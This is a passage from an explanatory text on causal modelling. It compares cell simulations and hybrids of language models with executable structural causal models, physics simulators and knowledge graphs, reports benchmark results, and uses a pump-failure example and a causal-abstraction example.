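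Two other simulations cover different bacteria. In 2020, Macklin and colleagues modeled 43% of the well-characterized genes of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. The simulation showed that published measurements of the cell's machinery for making proteins and RNA were too low to account for its growth. It also correctly predicted how long certain proteins last. In 2022, Thornburg and colleagues simulated a laboratory-made bacterium with 493 genes and reproduced its doubling time.

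None of these simulations has been tested on the human-cell tasks, so nobody can rank them against the networks. Thornburg's bacterium is easier to simulate because very few of its genes regulate others. A human cell has about 40 times as many genes and elaborate regulation, and most of its reaction rates haven't been measured.

### When there are no experiments to borrow

Simple methods do well on gene silencing largely because researchers have already run so many experiments. Mean Difference works because cells receive treatments at random. Using it on the pump logs from section 1 would lead us to conclude that coolant causes failures, but using an SCM that includes load would not. The gene-silencing rankings could therefore reverse in a field such as economics, where researchers often have records of people's choices but can rarely assign a policy at random.

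Physical equations could also work better in other fields. Engineers know the laws that govern a pump much better than biologists know the reaction rates in a human cell, and they can measure most of the parameters without damaging the pump. The gene tests are less informative about how knowledge graphs would perform outside biology, because GEARS can learn from thousands of experiments on neighboring genes, and a graph built from pump manuals has no comparable data to learn from.

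Even with abundant experiments, researchers cannot answer counterfactual questions about single cells, just as the drug trial in section 1 could not answer them for single patients. Measuring a cell's RNA usually destroys the cell, so researchers cannot compare the same cell before and after treatment. If a gene's average activity falls by 10%, every cell may have changed slightly, or a tenth of the cells may have switched the gene off completely. The measurements can often distinguish these two patterns, but they cannot show how active the gene would have been in a particular treated cell without the treatment.

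## What is gained by combining the approaches?

The graphs in GEARS improved its predictions about genes that nobody had silenced. Other researchers also combine two kinds of model so that one makes up for a weakness of the other. Earlier sections described weather models that mix equations with neural networks, and networks pre-trained on simulated SCMs. The table lists four more combinations.

| Combination | Weakness it should repair | Source of the causal structure |
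|---|---|---|
| Language model and executable SCM | Language models make mistakes in long chains of reasoning | The program, which a person or the language model writes |
| Language model and simulator | Language models are poor at working out how an altered scene would unfold | Physical laws and a reconstruction of the scene |
| Language model and knowledge graph | A model's recall has gaps, and nobody can look up its sources | The links stored in the graph |
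| Neural networks inside an SCM | People can rarely write down an SCM's equations | A causal graph that people supply |

Most of these combinations outperform at least one of their parts, but a mistake in the last column carries through to the answer.

### Language models and executable causal models

Suppose an engineer describes pump 17 in ordinary words, and a language model turns her description into the three-line SCM from section 2. A program can then calculate what would have happened with coolant, without arithmetic errors.

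Programs in ProbLog, the logic language from section 6, can do this by keeping two copies of the rules that share the same random factors. The engineer enters Tuesday's failure in the first copy, switches the coolant on in the second, and reads off the chance of survival. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* presents a method that needs only one copy. It deletes the rules that set the coolant and inserts the chosen setting wherever another rule mentions coolant. This cut computing time by about 35%. The method is proven to give correct answers if the program faithfully represents the SCM.

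Writing a faithful program is harder than running it. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to turn three medical models into programs. When it added one variable at a time, it got the structure right in 52 of 100 attempts for a stroke-severity scale, and in 84 and 74 for two small probability networks. When it wrote each program in one go, it got the structure right in only 20, 69 and 51 attempts, respectively. Larger language models would probably do better.

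The test checked only whether the program matched its source. If the engineer's description reverses the arrow between load and coolant, as in section 2, a program that matches it will give harmful advice even though its calculations are correct.

Researchers also use executable SCMs to test and train language models, which have to reason without running any code. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses short programs with a hidden number, r. For example, a program might return x + r if r is below 5, and x × r otherwise. If the program returned 12 when x was 2, the model has to work out what it would have returned had x been 3. To do this, the model has to infer that r is 6 and keep it fixed, which gives 18.

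Strong models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, were 25% to 40% less accurate on such questions than on versions that revealed the hidden number. They usually went wrong when inferring that number. Some tried every possible value, and others assumed one. Larger Qwen models calculated more accurately but were no better at planning the three steps.

Vashishtha and colleagues then trained small models in two ways. In imitation training, the model copied a stronger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it tried problems itself and received a reward for correct answers. Both used only programs with simple "if" conditions. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B:

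| Test programs | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer chains of conditions | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Several hidden numbers | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| "While" loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Reinforcement learning also improved performance on word problems with a hidden quantity, such as an unknown service fee, but imitation did not. The model seems to have learned a method that carries over to new problems, although it still failed on most programs with loops.

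Astorga and colleagues trained models on increasingly large SCMs whose variables had meaningless four-letter names. The models attempted questions about interventions and counterfactuals, a program checked their answers by running the SCM, and training used only the correct solutions. The tests used new SCMs with up to ten variables, and an answer usually had to give the right value for every variable.

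| | New SCMs with meaningless names | Medical SCMs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B without this training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 without this training | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The model improved on medical SCMs even though it had never trained on any. But a newer model of similar size did better on them without the special training. In another test, Qwen2.5-7B improved about as much from SCMs it wrote as from SCMs written by GPT-5. The training apparently helped by giving the model practice in tracing effects through a system, whether or not the system was realistic. The questions always included the complete SCM, so this training would not help an engineer decide which way the arrow between load and coolant should point.

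### Language models and simulators

A language model that watches a video of colliding balls has no direct evidence of what would have happened without one of them. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMind*, let the model rebuild the scene and run it again:

1. Vision programs find each object, estimate its shape and distance, and track its movement.
2. Another program fits the objects' starting speeds, friction, bounciness and relative masses, so that the simulated paths match the video.
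3. If the question is what would happen without the red ball, the system deletes the ball and recomputes the motion.
4. The language model reads the list of resulting collisions and answers.

*Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to soft objects, cloth, ropes and fluids. The language model selects a representation for each object and can change it if the simulation does not match the video. For example, it may switch from a rigid representation to a soft one if the object bends in the video.

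Both systems use Gemini 3 Flash as their language model. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on CLEVRER, a test with computer-generated videos of colliding objects:

| | Explain an event | Predict what comes next | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 50.3% | 42.7% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 77.2% | 85.7% | 51.3% |
| PhysMind | 77.0% | 67.0% | 70.6% |
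| Asking the World | 83.9% | 88.6% | 75.2% |

GPT-5.5 saw only eight still frames from each video, so the comparison with Gemini 3 Flash alone is fairer. A further test shows that PhysMind relied on the simulation to answer counterfactual questions. When it could use the reconstructed paths but could not run the altered scene, its accuracy on these questions fell from 71.9% to 16.2% on 100 videos, while its accuracy on predictions barely changed.

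Most of the remaining errors came from the reconstruction. Yang and colleagues traced each of PhysMind's 117 wrong answers on those videos to the earliest visible mistake:

| Where the error began | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Finding objects and tracking their positions | 37 |
| Fitting speeds, friction and collisions | 33 |
| Small inaccuracies in the paths | 23 |
| Objects that were barely visible | 15 |
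| Other | 9 |

Such mistakes grow as the simulation runs. If a vision program merges two balls into one outline, it will get their positions and speeds wrong, and the simulation may show a collision that would never happen. Even a tiny error in a path can later turn a near miss into a hit.

Fitting the parameters badly does similar damage. When Zeng and colleagues kept the simulator but replaced their search method with random guesses, using the same number of trial simulations, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 43.4%. The insurer faces the same problem with pump 17, because the answer depends on whether the pump had a worn seal or a hot start (section 7).

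The advantage is smaller or absent on some harder tests. In Physion++, a model must predict whether two objects will touch in scenes where the answer depends on hidden properties such as mass and friction. PhysMind got 59.6% of the 384 scenes right and GPT-5.5 got 58.1%, a difference of six scenes. On counterfactual questions about fluids, cloth and other materials, Asking the World scored 63.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 69.5%. Asking the World did better on 60 real videos of billiards, bouncing balls and toy cars, with 71.7% against GPT-5.5's 43.3%, but GPT-5.5 was again given only eight frames of each video.

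Wang, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning*, used a video generator instead of physical equations. To find out what would happen if somebody removed a stick from the path of a fluid, they used an image program to erase the stick from the starting picture. The generator then produced a video of what would follow, and a language model used the video to answer the question.

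On counterfactual questions about fluids, simulation was more accurate than step-by-step verbal reasoning, by 10 percentage points with Gemini 3 Pro and by 17 with a much smaller model. On questions about the properties of bouncing balls, it was 27 points less accurate. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose between the two methods for each question, which gave the best average accuracy.

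These gains are possible even though video generators responded badly to altered scenes in section 8, because a multiple-choice question about which container the fluid will reach requires only a roughly correct video. Simulation with Gemini 3 Pro still answered at most about 54% of the fluid counterfactuals correctly. A video generator also has no equations to inspect, so an engineer could not tell whether a wrong answer came from the edited picture or from the motion generated from it.

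### Language models and knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph can supply facts that a language model does not recall, but it may also supply far too many. In Hetionet, a biomedical graph, 32 paths connect the drug raloxifene to melanoma through one other item, and allowing two items in between raises the number to 1,031. One of the more useful paths runs through a gene that the drug makes more active and that is known to be associated with melanoma.

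Susanti and Färber (2025), in *Paths to Causality*, trained a program to pick such paths. They first gave a language model one path at a time and asked it whether one item causes the other. Paths that led the model to the answer human experts had chosen received high scores, and the program learned to predict these scores. For a new pair of items, it adds the paths with the highest predicted scores to the question.

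The table shows F1 scores for Llama 3 8B on two biomedical tests. The trained rankings differ only in how their scores were learned.

| Paths added to the question | Genes and diseases | Pairs of genes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| Random paths | 62.9% | 41.2% |
| Worst of four trained rankings | 64.9% | 38.7% |
| Best of four trained rankings | 77.8% | 57.1% |

On genes and diseases, random paths account for about two-thirds of the largest gain, so most of that gain did not come from careful selection. On pairs of genes, most ways of adding paths made the model worse. Across all models and tests, random paths raised the score by 12.5 points on average.

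These tests also mainly measure whether the language model can recognize causal claims, which is easier than discovering a cause. The experts had labeled sentences, such as one stating that a gene contributes to the growth of prostate cancer, and the model received the text too.

Susanti and Färber also tried to recover the network of 11 signaling molecules from section 3. With the best ranking, the language model found 12 of the 19 accepted connections and reported no false ones, which gave it an F1 score of 77%, compared with 44% for the PC algorithm. Without the graph, the language model found three connections.

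However, PC used only the measurements, while the language model and the graph could draw on decades of published biology. Experts had used the same kind of knowledge to decide which connections were correct. The result shows that looking up known causes can work better than inferring them from data, but it gives little reason to expect success with a new pump whose faults nobody has described.

Retrieval-augmented generation adds retrieved facts to a language model's question, and is called GraphRAG when the facts come from a graph. Nwaiwu, Jongsawat and Tungkasthan (2025), in *Compressed Causal Reasoning*, tested GraphRAG on 3,000 questions from CLadder, using a version of Llama 3 8B compressed to save memory. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.1% on intervention questions and from 51.1% to 51.7% overall, which is still close to the 50% expected from guessing yes or no.

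The design makes even this small gain hard to interpret. Nwaiwu and colleagues created the "causal facts" by putting a label in front of each correct answer in the benchmark. The software retrieved the three facts worded most like the question. If a stored answer includes details of its question, the model may receive the solution it is supposed to work out. If the answer is only "yes" or "no", it contains no causal knowledge. Either way, the test does not show whether a graph of causes and effects helps a language model reason.

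### Neural networks inside an SCM

The neural causal models from section 4 learn an SCM's equations from data, but somebody still has to supply the causal graph and choose its variables. Data are often too detailed, for example when they record the spending of every household in a country.

Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. Besides grouping variables, as section 4 mentioned, Xia and Bareinboim decide which detailed values count as the same. For example, the carbohydrates, fat and protein in a meal become one variable, calories. With the three nutrients in grams, the rule is

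calories = 4 × carbohydrates + 9 × fat + 4 × protein

so 50 grams of carbohydrate and 50 grams of protein both count as 200 calories. Groups must not affect each other in a loop.

A coarse model is faithful for a question if it gives the same answer as the detailed model, after adding up the probabilities of all detailed outcomes that count as the same coarse outcome. For interventions, this has to hold for every detailed action that counts as the same coarse action. If protein and carbohydrates affect body weight differently, then "eat 200 calories" does not have a single effect, and a model that tracks only calories is not faithful for questions about that intervention's effect on weight.

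A model can be faithful for associations but not for interventions. Xia and Bareinboim give the example of a cancer drug that patients take in two doses. Half the patients are wealthy, and 64% of them take both doses, compared with 4% of the others. Wealthy patients who take both doses recover 90% of the time, thanks partly to better nutrition and care. Everybody else recovers 10% of the time. Among patients who take both doses, 85.3% recover, because nearly all of them are wealthy. If everybody took both doses, only 50% would recover.

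Suppose researchers merge the two doses into one variable, "treated", and leave out wealth. Their coarse model can match every observed frequency, including the 85.3%. But if the model includes no hidden common cause of treatment and recovery, it predicts that 85.3% would recover if everybody received the treatment.

A neural causal model would make the same mistake if its graph left out the common cause. If the graph included it, the two searches from section 4 would find that the recovery rate could be anywhere from 29% to 95%, and the program would report that the rate cannot be determined from the data. The networks and the data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the graph people assumed.

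Merging values can mislead the pump company too, because "coolant on" may cover different valve settings (section 2). Suppose fully open and half-open valves are equally common at high load. If pumps fail in 20% of periods with the valve fully open and 40% with it half open, the logs show the familiar 30%. A coarse model trained on those logs would predict a 30% failure rate for any order to turn the coolant on, but an order to open every valve fully would lower the rate to 20%. The engineer has to record the two settings separately to find out whether they are interchangeable.
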